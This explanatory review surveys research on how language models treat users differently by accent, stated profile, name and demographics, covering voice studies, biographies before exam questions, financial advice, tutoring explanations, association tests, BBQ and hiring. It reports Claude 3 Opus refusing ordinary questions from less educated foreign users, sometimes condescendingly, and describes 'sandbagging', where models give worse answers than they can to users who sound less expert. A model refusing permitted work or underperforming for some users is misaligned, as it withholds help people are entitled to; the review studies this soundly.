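Suppose the model suggests cooking to 60% of one group and 40% of another, and hiking to everyone else. The average share for each activity is 0.5, and each group differs from it by 0.1, so the score is 100 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 20. With two groups, the score is the percentage of answers that the groups do not have in common. The highest score in the study was 46, for differences between male and female voices. By the study's formula, the overlap is then 54%, although Lin and colleagues say that such groups barely overlap.

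The table gives the results for accent.

| Task | Average score over 12 models | Models with a statistically significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest hobbies | 12.3 | 6 |
| Profile a shopper | 11.7 | 3 |
| Write a story | 9.9 | 6 |
| Cast an actor | 8.3 | 3 |
| Review a job candidate | 2.3 | 1 |

Only 19 of the 60 combinations of model and task showed a significant effect of accent. Because each person spoke only once, chance can produce quite high scores. One model's score of 14.2 on hobbies was not significant, while another model's score of 5.6 was. The averages in the table are therefore quite noisy. The pattern across tasks is more reliable, because Lin and colleagues also found the highest scores on hobbies and the lowest on job candidates in a second set of recordings.

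The low score for job candidates may only mean that the models avoided judging them. Most models described nearly every candidate as moderately competent and worth average pay, and four models scored exactly zero. A recruiter could not use such reviews to choose between candidates. If a better prompt forced the models to make distinctions, accent might begin to affect their reviews.

The high score for hobbies is also hard to interpret. Everyone read the same paragraph, and the model was instructed to rely on implicit context from the audio, so it had little except the voice on which to base its suggestions. Different suggestions for Korean and French speakers may reflect stereotypes, but neither group necessarily got worse advice. Because the study included no native speakers for comparison, it cannot show whether a foreign accent leads to worse service.

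### Polite but less helpful

Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, measured the quality of models' advice. They wrote 40 questions, made a second version of each with hesitations, and used voice cloning to produce all 80 in 12 voices, one male and one female for each of six English accents. Three models each answered all 960 recordings, giving 2,880 replies.

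When an LLM judge rated each reply separately for helpfulness, the differences between accents were no larger than chance would produce. A weak pattern appeared when the judge compared replies in pairs. Replies to the Eastern European accent won 142 comparisons and lost 192, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the researchers singled out the accent with the worst record among six, and correcting for that would raise the probability to about 4%.

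Human raters saw a clearer difference. Eighteen people read sets of four replies, without knowing the accents, and picked the most and least helpful. From these choices, the researchers estimated a worth π for each accent, such that the chance of preferring a reply to accent a over a reply to accent b is

π_a / (π_a + π_b).

Replies to the American accent had a worth of 0.202 and replies to the Eastern European accent 0.114, so a rater would prefer the reply to the American accent about 64% of the time. The figure was 62% against the Chinese accent. Both differences were statistically significant. But the Indian accent had the highest worth, 0.249, and the southern British accent had only 0.152, so the raters did not simply prefer the replies to native speakers.

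In 88% of the paired comparisons, the judge found the replies equally respectful. The poorly rated replies were mostly vague and about half as long as the good ones. A user who got one would probably not suspect that their accent had affected it.

Mishearing does not explain the whole pattern. OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni transcribed the Eastern European accent more accurately than any other, getting 5.8% of the words wrong. Mishearing may explain some of the results for LFM2-Audio, the third model, which had the largest gap in helpfulness. It transcribed the southern British accent best and was most helpful to speakers with that accent. However, it sometimes answered questions it should have transcribed, so its error rates are hard to interpret. The strongest model, Qwen3-Omni, produced only 4 of the 879 poorly rated replies. As with languages, better models seem to have smaller gaps.

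The study's main weakness is that it used only one voice for each combination of accent and gender. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues acknowledge that any peculiarity of that speaker, or of the cloning, would look like an effect of accent. Fixing this requires more speakers rather than more questions.

The cloning may also have weakened the accents. When asked to name the accent, the three models answered "American" in 171 of 180 cases. The researchers used an automatic score called UTMOS to check that the recordings sounded about equally natural. But *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) found that UTMOS gives lower scores to Japanese people who speak English less proficiently, even in recordings of real human speech. If UTMOS generally gives strong foreign accents lower scores, equal scores could mean that the cloned accents were mild. *CodecMOS-Accent*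 (2026) suggests that synthetic voices lean towards American English because most of their training data does. If the cloned accents were weakened, the experiment would understate the effect of a strong accent.

The Eastern European woman's voice received the lowest average rating of any group, 3.15 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for the southern British woman's voice. Human listeners can show a similar combination of gender and accent bias. Researchers at the Australian National University played 30 voices to 153 professionals, who rated women with non-Anglo accents as less employable but did not mark men down for their accents. Models might have learned the same prejudice from human writing, but one woman's cloned voice is too little evidence to show this.

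## What the model is told about the user

A person's writing or voice can hint at who they are, but many chatbots also receive this information directly in a user profile. The profile can change the chatbot's answers even to unrelated questions.

### How a profile reaches the model

Besides what users say about themselves, a profile can contain details the model inferred from earlier conversations and saved. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a study of how models invent details about their users, tested a memory record with separate fields for direct observations, preferences, personality traits, demographics and predictions. The model updated the record after each of eight messages, with instructions to keep every entry the new message did not directly contradict. The researchers chose this rule to imitate real memory systems, which tend to keep what they have saved. A wrong guess about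 someone's age or schooling could last a long time, because the user may never say anything that contradicts it.

Models are fairly bad at guessing a user's social and demographic traits from a single conversation. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a user was Black, White or of unknown race. GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of Black users when the profile stated their race, 9% to 36% when it gave only a first name, and under 2% when the model had only an earlier conversation. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) had Kimi K2.6, a much larger open-weight model than the others they tested, guess seven traits from real conversations. It did better than always guessing the most common group for only two traits, gender and English proficiency.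 Models might learn much more from a memory built up over months.

A user profile can help. A vegetarian who asks for recipes does not have to mention their diet every time, and a beginner can get a plainer explanation. But the model may also use details that have no bearing on the question. According to *The Personalization Trap* (2025), adding a user profile to memory significantly changed the scores of 11 out of 15 models on tests of emotional understanding, and nearly all of the 11 got worse. Several strong models also scored differently for wealthy, well-connected users than for users facing economic or social barriers.

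### Biographies in front of exam questions

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026, provides the most detailed evidence that a profile can make answers less accurate. The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, three models that newer ones have long since replaced. They used 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and put a short biography of the user before each one. One biography introduces Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate. Another, in broken English, introduces Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village, had little schooling and likes fishing and fixing old cars.

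All three models were significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when given no biography. The results on SciQ were more mixed. Accuracy fell most overall for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

In one experiment, the researchers kept the hobbies and other details the same and varied only education and country. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

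| Model and test | No biography | US, high education | Iran, high education | US, low education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
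| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |

Claude's SciQ score was about 25 points lower when the user's biography described a less educated Iranian rather than a highly educated one. For the American biographies, the drop was only about 2 points. None of GPT-4's differences was significant. Llama 3 did worse on SciQ with every biography, including that of the highly educated American, so low education cannot be the main reason. On TruthfulQA, it did better with most of the biographies than without one.

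A different set of biographies gave somewhat different results. Claude scored about 80% on SciQ for less educated Iranians, instead of 69%, and GPT-4 lost 2 to 3 points on that test for less educated users from the United States, Iran and China. Among highly educated users, country made essentially no difference to GPT-4's and Llama 3's scores. But Claude did worse for the highly educated Iranians, and on TruthfulQA it did better for the highly educated Chinese users than with no biography.

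Claude also refused to answer more often, declining 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The combination of less education and foreign origin seems to have mattered, because the rate was 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for highly educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less educated foreigners no more often than they did with no biography. In one case, Claude would not tell a less educated Russian which type of bomb releases much of its energy as heat, and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. With no biography, it answered "nuclear" and explained why. Refusals counted as incorrect answers, so they account for part of Claude's lower accuracy.

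Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. Some of the published replies suggest that Claude had misunderstood its role. Asked about investing, it wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." Claude seems to be speaking as the villager, perhaps because it took the user's biography as a part to play. This reply is as useless to a real user as a condescending refusal, but if Claude was confused about who was speaking, a clearly labelled profile might prevent it.

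The researchers acknowledge that their model-generated biographies are caricatures that may exaggerate the effect, and that people do not usually introduce themselves this way before asking a question. Another problem is that Alexei's biography changes his English as well as his background. Zhou and colleagues found that clumsy English alone can lower the quality of replies.

### Why training might teach this

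Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the cause may lie in post-training. A rater who believes that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis may prefer an answer that repeats this myth over a correct one, and training then rewards the wrong answer. If raters who know less about a subject also write prompts that sound less expert, the model can learn to agree with misconceptions when users sound like those raters. Researchers call this sandbagging, because the model gives a worse answer than it could.

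Refusals would need a different explanation. If raters penalise answers that might mislead someone, a model could learn to withhold answers when the user seems unlikely to understand them. Claude's replies sometimes included this reason, calling a question too technical for someone with the user's life experience.

The pattern of errors partly fits the first idea. The losses of GPT-4 and Llama 3 for less educated users were clearest on the TruthfulQA questions written to exploit models' weaknesses. But Claude, which had the largest losses, did not do especially badly on those questions. The researchers did not compare the same model before and after post-training, which would be the obvious test. They also mention biased text in pretraining, which could produce the same results.

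### Whether newer models still do it

Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of this experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether current leading models give less accurate answers to users with biographies like Alexei's. Two newer experiments cover parts of the question.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two newer open-weight models the openings of Wikipedia sentences to complete. Gemma 3 12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user claimed to be a Black man than when he claimed to be a White man, and 1.8 points less likely when he claimed to be Singaporean. Qwen3-VL-8B never refused. Across all conditions, only 2% of refusals cited a policy or plainly declined. In the rest, the model avoided the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. The experiment shows that stating an identity can still affect whether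 a small model complies, but it did not vary the user's education.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or race to seven models from 2024 and 2025. When the user's message stated the trait, the study found significant differences between groups in 20 of 24 combinations of trait and task. It found them in 9 combinations with real conversation histories, and in 1 when the only clue was a name in the system prompt (the developer's instructions that precede a conversation). Weeber and colleagues think models treat an explicit statement as a sign that the user wants an answer tailored to it. This seems plausible, as people rarely mention their race before asking an unrelated question unless they think it matters. If the explanation is right, experiments with stated identities will overestimate how differently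 a model treats people who just ask their question.

### Names and real conversations

OpenAI's 2024 study of names in ChatGPT is closer to ordinary use because Eloundou and colleagues replayed stored chats with different names in the user's profile. Overall quality was the same for every group, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT is judging you based on your name* quotes OpenAI as saying that under 1% of the differences caused by names reflected a harmful stereotype. The rate depended on the task, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us* reports that the highest rate of gender bias was 2%, for stories by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer models generally did better, although ChatGPT's memory feature seemed to increase gender bias. Racial and ethnic stereotypes appeared in 0.1% to 1% of responses.

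One of the sharpest disagreements between the judge model and human raters involved a riddle that asks how many murderers are left in a room after you kill one of the five. ChatGPT told Rashad there were still five, counting Rashad, and told Brady there were four. The judge gave this pair a harmful-stereotype score of 0.99, while human raters gave it 0.06. OpenAI still tests for first-person fairness, and its 2026 *GPT-5.6* system card includes a section on it.

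Tonneau and colleagues ran a larger test on newer models, with 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice. When the only signal of race was a name or an earlier conversation, average outcomes for Black and White users were nearly equal. Stating the user's race or writing in African American English often produced gaps, but not always in the same direction. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two ways of signalling race gave clearly opposite results. In salary advice, GPT-5.2 suggested about $1,240 more for users it identified as Black than for those it identified as White, other things being equal. A test that uses a single signal can therefore easily get the direction of a gap wrong.

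Neplenbroek and colleagues used tens of thousands of real conversations from people who had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other traits. They added an unrelated question to the end of each conversation and compared three open-weight models' answers across groups. Where suggested salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged about $360. On yes-or-no questions about benefits, law, medicine and politics, no more than 2.5 answers in 50 differed between groups. Yet the salaries suggested after two individual conversations could differ by $20,000.

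The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the answer better than the user's demographic traits did. Someone who had been discussing a job search got a different salary figure from someone who had been planning a trip. This difference is arbitrary, and it could create a disparity between groups if one group discusses certain topics more often. The gaps between groups were small, but the models could answer only with a number or a yes or no, which left no room for differences in tone or detail.

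### Financial advice

Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, collected 31,734 replies from GPT-4o to invented Indian users asking for financial advice. The model also estimated each user's income, savings and wealth before and after following the advice. In the basic comparison, its estimates for men were 60% higher than for otherwise identical women before the advice and 47% higher after it.

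These averages exaggerate the typical gap because a few older profiles had very large estimates. GPT-4o estimated the average starting wealth of 70-year-olds at 699,000 rupees and that of 25-year-olds at about 14,000. The median man started with 27,000 rupees in total and the median woman with 25,000, a gap of 8%. After the advice, the medians were 120,000 and 100,000, a gap of 20%. So for a typical profile, most of the gap came from what the model predicted the advice would achieve.

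When the profile named the user's district, the average gender gap fell to 2.5% before the advice and 7.9% after it. Mahajan concludes that the model relies more on gender when it has no information about place. But all the district profiles seem to have used the same age, while the basic profiles ranged from 18 to 70. The gap was largest among the oldest users, so leaving them out could explain much of the fall.

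The model's predictions also varied by caste. It predicted about 73,000 rupees less for members of the Other Backward Classes than for users in the General category, and about 114,000 less for members of the Scheduled Castes. It treated users who didn't state their caste much like General users. According to an LLM judge, women more often received suggestions about cautious saving, community groups and working from home, while men received more about investing and starting a business, but a keyword count showed little difference in topics. Mahajan tested only GPT-4o, which is an old model.

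For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), an American study of GPT-5.2, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 adults to write prompts describing their finances and requesting advice on spending and investing. The researchers then simulated people who followed the model's advice every year, giving them the same luck with jobs and markets whichever group's prompts they used. Average wealth at 60 was $60,000 (4.1%) lower with prompts written by women than with prompts written by men. It was 5.7% lower with prompts from people who had never used AI for financial advice than with prompts from people who had.

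To find out how much of the gender gap came from the wording, the researchers took prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. They then estimated

change in share of diversified funds = β_D × (a woman wrote it) + β_S × (the label says woman) + controls.

β_D measures the effect of what women write, and β_S measures the effect of the label when the text is identical. Both effects were also measured for race. The results are in percentage points of the user's savings.

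| Comparison | Effect of the writer's own words | Effect of the added label |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | −0.96 | −0.54 |
| Black and White users | +0.66 | +0.03 |
| Asian and White users | −0.65 | −0.16 |

About two-thirds of the gender difference came from what users wrote and one-third from the gender label. Men wrote more about stocks, and women more about debt and safe deposits. Race labels had no significant effect. These figures describe advice for a single year, so the same shares do not necessarily apply to the 4.1% wealth gap.

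The effect of the label is small compared with the random variation between runs. Across five runs of the same prompt, the recommended share of equities had a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. That randomness tends to even out over many years of advice, while a tilt against one group does not. The advice would still move most users of either gender closer to what economists recommend, with larger savings and broader investments. A smaller share of equities is not necessarily worse, since it carries less risk.

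### Explanations for students

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether models explain science and maths differently to different students. They created 100 student profiles for India and 100 for the United States and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 2.5-32B. Profiles for both countries included traits such as income, gender, disability and type of college. The Indian profiles also included caste and language of schooling, and the US profiles included race. In one task the model chose an explanation from five levels of difficulty, and in another it wrote its own.

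Income affected the level of the explanations in every model and both countries. The differences between income groups ranged from 0.21 to 0.81 standard deviations, small to large by the usual rule of thumb. In India, the language of schooling had the largest effect, and the most complex explanations all went to students from English-language schools. The gap between the most and least privileged combinations of traits reached 2.55 school grades.

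The grade levels come from readability formulas based mainly on word and sentence length. They measure how hard a text is to read, not how much mathematics it contains, and a good teacher may explain a difficult idea in short sentences. Gupta and colleagues accept that simpler explanations are not necessarily worse. Their comparison of students at the same college is therefore more telling. Low-income students and students from oppressed castes at the Indian Institutes of Technology, which admit students through a very hard entrance exam, got explanations about 0.9 grades simpler than their privileged classmates. A model told that a student has passed that exam has good evidence of the student's ability, and low income is a poor reason to discount it.

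### When adapting to a user is good service

Gupta and colleagues argue that teaching should depend on what students know, not on who they are. This is a good general rule when the model has evidence about what the user knows or wants. A woman who asks about safe deposits should get a good answer about safe deposits. Recommending fewer shares because she wrote "I am a woman" is harder to defend. Women live longer on average, which could justify different retirement advice, but a longer retirement is not an obvious reason to hold fewer shares.

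Following the user's wording can also preserve a disadvantage. If someone never mentions shares because nobody has explained them, an adviser who keeps to the topics in the question may leave that person poorer. A good human adviser would ask about goals and income before recommending anything. Asking would also be better than guessing a user's wealth, as the task in the Indian study required GPT-4o to do. Its guesses broadly matched real differences between groups, but even an accurate group average can be badly wrong about the person asking.

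Simplifying the language of an answer is different from changing its content. Alexei might appreciate short sentences about how a nuclear bomb works, but he would still need the correct answer. For factual questions, developers can change the user profile and check whether the answer keeps the essential facts. Advice is harder to check because two different recommendations may both be reasonable, and the user sees only one of them.

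Personalisation may also change what users reveal. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. Some used a model that remembered earlier conversations or had their survey answers, and others used one with no personal information. The personalised models changed people's attitudes and behaviour when they sought advice and shared information. What people share one day can enter their profile and shape the next day's advice, an effect that a single-message experiment cannot measure.

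## Stereotyped associations inside the model

A name in a user profile can shift a model's advice only if the model has linked that name to something else, such as a job, an income level or a trait. Models form these links during pretraining, and post-training can hide a link without removing it.

### From word patterns to associations

If "she" follows "the nurse said" more often than "he" does in the training text, a model predicts better by giving "she" a higher probability. It learns this association the same way it learns to associate Paris with France, and nothing in the training distinguishes the stereotype from the fact.

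Neutral words can also pick up good or bad associations from the words that appear near them. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, give the example of "cause" and "restore". People rate both words as neutral, but "cause" tends to appear near damage and illness, and "restore" near peace and health. Group names can pick up associations in the same way, even if no single sentence in the training text is hostile.

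Post-training then teaches the model what to say about groups. A model's stated bias, which it expresses when asked directly about a group, can differ widely from its acted-on bias, which is the effect of a group label on a task about something else. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, recount an experiment in which GPT-3.5 completed templates with sentences such as "Women are nurses as men are surgeons" and then labelled its own sentences as wrong.

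Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, looked for the cause by comparing Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. In some prompts they asked the model whether it agreed with a stereotype, and in others they asked it to match the words "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". An unbiased model would match "black" with the negative word half the time.

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
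|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the stereotype when asked | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Matches "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The post-trained model seems to have treated the words as colours. When the researchers specified in the prompt that the words meant colours, the figure was almost the same, at 93.6%. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, it fell to 38.5%. Tests of the internal signals in a smaller Llama model also suggested that it treated the words as colours. Sun and colleagues conclude that post-training suppresses a stereotype only when the model recognises that the subject is race.

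That conclusion is plausible, and it would also explain why models give speakers of African American English low ratings when the prompt never mentions race. But the rise to 91.4% is weak evidence that post-training made the model more prejudiced against people. English has long used "black" for bad things and "white" for good ones, and the model may just be following that convention if it treats the words as colours. With names, which can only refer to people, the post-trained model showed a slight bias in the opposite direction.

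### Questions whose right answer is "unknown"

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ, has been a standard test of stereotyping since 2022. Its multiple-choice questions come in an ambiguous version and a version that settles the answer. An invented example shows the format:

- **Ambiguous:** Money went missing from a café. The owner spoke to Maria Lopez, a cleaner, and Susan Clark, a lawyer. Who took the money?
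- **Settled:** The same text continues: "The camera showed Susan Clark opening the till while Maria Lopez was outside."

The options are Maria Lopez, Susan Clark and "can't be determined". The correct answer is "can't be determined" for the ambiguous version and Susan Clark for the settled one. BBQ also includes the reverse question (who did not take the money?), so that researchers don't mistake a model's habit of always naming the same person for a stereotype. In other settled versions the facts fit the stereotype, so researchers can compare accuracy when the facts fit it and when they don't.

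The bias score starts from the answers that name a person:

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that name a person) − 1.

The bias score s is 1 if every answer that names someone fits the stereotype and 0 if half of them do. For ambiguous questions, researchers multiply s by the error rate. Suppose a model answers "can't be determined" to 980 of 1,000 ambiguous questions and names someone in the other 20, following the stereotype 18 times. Then s is 2 × 18/20 − 1 = 0.8, but the reported score is 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. The low score correctly reflects how rarely the model guesses, but it obscures the fact that nearly all the guesses follow the stereotype, which would matter in software that ranks people and has no "unknown" option.

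On ambiguous BBQ questions, a model that rarely guesses gets a low bias score even if its guesses lean toward stereotypes, because the score is scaled by the error rate. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave six models BBQ questions that combine race with gender or with social class. On the ambiguous questions about race and gender, five of the six chose "unknown" at least 99% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 never named anyone, so it had no bias score. On those about race and class, no model scored above 0.05. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.05 and answered 82% of the questions correctly. Dividing its score by its error rate of 0.18 gives about 0.28, which means roughly 64% of its guesses fitted the stereotype. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, guessed far more often, but its guesses showed almost no lean toward or against the stereotype.

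On race and class questions with a settled answer, all six models were more accurate when that answer fitted the stereotype, by 10 to 18 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 80% of the time when the answer fitted the stereotype and 67% when it went against it. Some of the errors may be "unknown" answers, which are wrong here. Answering "can't be determined" is still unfair to the cleaner when camera footage shows that the lawyer did it.

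The size of this gap is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 97% correct over 20 runs on a balanced sample of the questions, but its four accuracy figures in the main experiment average under 90%. Boufaied and colleagues also report the opposite pattern for race and gender, where five models did better on answers that go against the stereotype. That result looks like a mistake, because the accuracy figures behind it are identical to the bias scores for all six models. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025.

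### Forcing a choice between two words

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to study associations. In the test, people sort words as fast as they can using two keys. Most people are quicker when a group shares a key with a trait that fits the stereotype. Researchers still disagree about whether this reveals personal prejudice or only patterns people have encountered around them.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the idea to chatbots. Their prompt gives a list of words and asks the model to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. With words about home and office, the score is

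(Julia's home words / all Julia's words) + (Ben's office words / all Ben's words) − 1.

Suppose a model assigns seven home words and seven office words to either Julia or Ben. If Julia gets six home words and two office words, Ben gets one home word and five office words, and the score is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1 ≈ 0.58. A score of 1 means that every pairing fits the stereotype, and 0 means that the pairings favor neither the stereotype nor its reverse.

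The prompt has no "unknown" option, and none of the eight models refused to answer. GPT-4 had chosen "not enough info" on 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions, but in one reply to this prompt it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. Across the eight models, bias was significant for 19 of 21 stereotypes, and larger models tended to have higher bias scores. The strongest racial results again came from the words "black" and "white". African and Arab names produced smaller effects, and Asian and Hispanic names produced none.

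Bai and colleagues then tested for bias in decisions. In one prompt, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. The decisions were less biased than the word pairings, and the bias shrank further when the model judged one person at a time. GPT-4 answered yes 91% of the time when asked whether female students should study science, and 100% of the time when asked about the humanities.

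To relate the two measures, the researchers had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt. A one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by e^0.986, or about 2.68, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. However, GPT-4 made the decision just after writing out its word pairings, and models tend to stay consistent with text they have already produced. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that the decision task closely mirrors the word test. The result shows that the two measures can be correlated under favourable conditions, but it does not establish that the association score predicts how a model would handle a real job application.

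All eight of those models are obsolete, but the associations persist in newer ones. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found no bias when it asked models directly, yet most of them paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender". Reasoning reduces the bias scores of some models. When Apsel and Jones turned on reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's average score over 15 stereotypes fell from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which does not reason by default. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed.

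Reasoning had no such effect on pairings of neutral words like "cause" and "restore". Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning applies values learned in post-training, which cover race and gender but not the tone of ordinary verbs. If so, reasoning would suppress the stereotype in the answer but leave the underlying association in place.

A high score does not always mean prejudice, either. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested whether models associate Straattaal, a variety of Dutch linked to multi-ethnic neighbourhoods, with names common among people with a migration background. Larger and newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, showed the strongest association. Naming the language varieties and ethnic groups explicitly raised some scores close to the maximum of 1, whereas making race obvious weakened the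 stereotype in Sun and colleagues' experiment. The results probably differ because the Dutch association partly reflects who speaks Straattaal, so a better-informed model scores higher.

### Counting reasoning tokens

Lee and Lai measured how much a model writes before it answers, much as the human test measures reaction time. Their prompt states a rule, such as "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family", and asks the model to sort one name. The other condition reverses the rule. The researchers ran ten such tests on five reasoning models and compared the number of reasoning tokens.

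Four of the models, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B, generally used more tokens when the rule broke the stereotype. o3-mini used 53% more on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse in the tests on race and gender. In the career and family test, it used about 67 more tokens when the rule fitted the stereotype. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

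A longer chain of reasoning could indicate bias, difficulty or caution, and difficulty explains much of the pattern in the first four models. All five models, including Claude, also used more tokens when the rule put flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, a pairing that has nothing to do with social prejudice. A rule that contradicts what usually goes together in text probably takes more reasoning to follow. The extra reasoning does reveal a learned association, but it doesn't change the answer, because the rule requires the model to put Steve under "family".

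Caution seems to matter more for Claude. Bias came up in 88% of its reasoning, compared with under 4% for the other models whose reasoning the researchers could read. Claude also refused 21% of the requests, and 84% of its refusals came when the rule fitted the stereotype. But caution does not fully explain the reversal, because the main analysis left out refusals, and bias came up more often under the rules that broke the stereotype, where Claude's reasoning was shorter. Lee and Lai do not identify the cause.

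They are more worried about o3-mini, because 85% of its refusals came when the rule broke the stereotype. They think this could reinforce the stereotype. But nearly all the refusals were in the race tests, where the reversed rule requires the model to class White names as unpleasant. A model could refuse that rule for the same reason it should refuse the original one. Token counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Adding arbitrary rules, such as sorting names into circles and squares, would at least show how much reasoning the task needs when no association is involved.

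### From association to harm

Evidence is mixed on whether stereotyped associations reliably lead to unfair decisions. If they do, a quick word test could replace much slower tests of hiring or lending. In 2021, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared measures of association with measures of unfair decisions across hundreds of trained models and found no reliable correlation. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) cautions that such early studies used older word representations and tasks quite unlike the decisions people now give to chatbots, and that some later work found stronger links.

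The most direct recent test, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), found almost no sign that models' associations between surnames and social status carry over into their decisions. It used Chilean surnames, some of which are typical of the country's elite. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, first divided 100 points between levels of social status for each surname. Seven gave significantly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones, and for Gemini the difference was 62 points. When the prompt allowed the models to say that a surname was not enough information to judge by, four of the eight always did so.

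The models then scored invented applicants, with the same evidence but different surnames, for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. For five models, including Gemini and Claude, the study ruled out an elite-surname effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. Results for the other three were less certain, but none showed a clear advantage for elite surnames. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20.

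That correlation is based on only eight models, so the true value could lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The small effects on decisions are stronger evidence. But each profile came with explicit evidence, and most prompts included instructions for weighing it, so a surname was unlikely to have much influence. Associations have more influence when a request is vaguer, like the one about Julia and Ben. The direction of the bias can also change, since some recent models favour historically disadvantaged candidates in hiring tests.

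The link is also weak because association tests use unusually clear signals. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) examined simple classifiers meant to detect bias in a model's internal states. Their detection score was a perfect 1.0 on matched sentences that differed only in an explicit group marker, but between 0.55 and 0.75 on realistic text, where such signals are faint. Guessing would score 0.5.

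A low association score doesn't guarantee fair decisions either. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested six models for anti-Muslim bias in text completions and in decisions they made as agents. The correlation between the two was only 0.34. About 38% of the prompts with a large gap in decisions produced violent completions less than 10% of the time, so a developer who checked only the completions would probably have judged those prompts safe.

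## Hiring and other choices between people

A model's word associations poorly predict how it will treat an applicant, so researchers also have models make the decision. They have studied hiring more than any other decision, partly because they can compare the results with decades of experiments on human employers.

### What human employers do

Bertrand and Mullainathan's 50% advantage for White-sounding names was only about 3.2 percentage points, because few applicants of either group heard back. Gao and colleagues report that employers called back about 6.5% of the applicants with Black-sounding names. In 2022 Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap in that experiment at 2.1 points in favour of White-sounding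 names. Gao and colleagues put it at 1.6 points, after adjusting for employer and job type.

Keita and colleagues also cite a review of more than 140 such experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination was widespread and had changed little over time. A prestigious degree does not seem to remove the disadvantage. *Fairness Is Not Enough* describes an American experiment in which Black graduates of universities such as Harvard and Stanford got only as many callbacks as White graduates of much less selective schools.

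### Fourteen models as hiring managers

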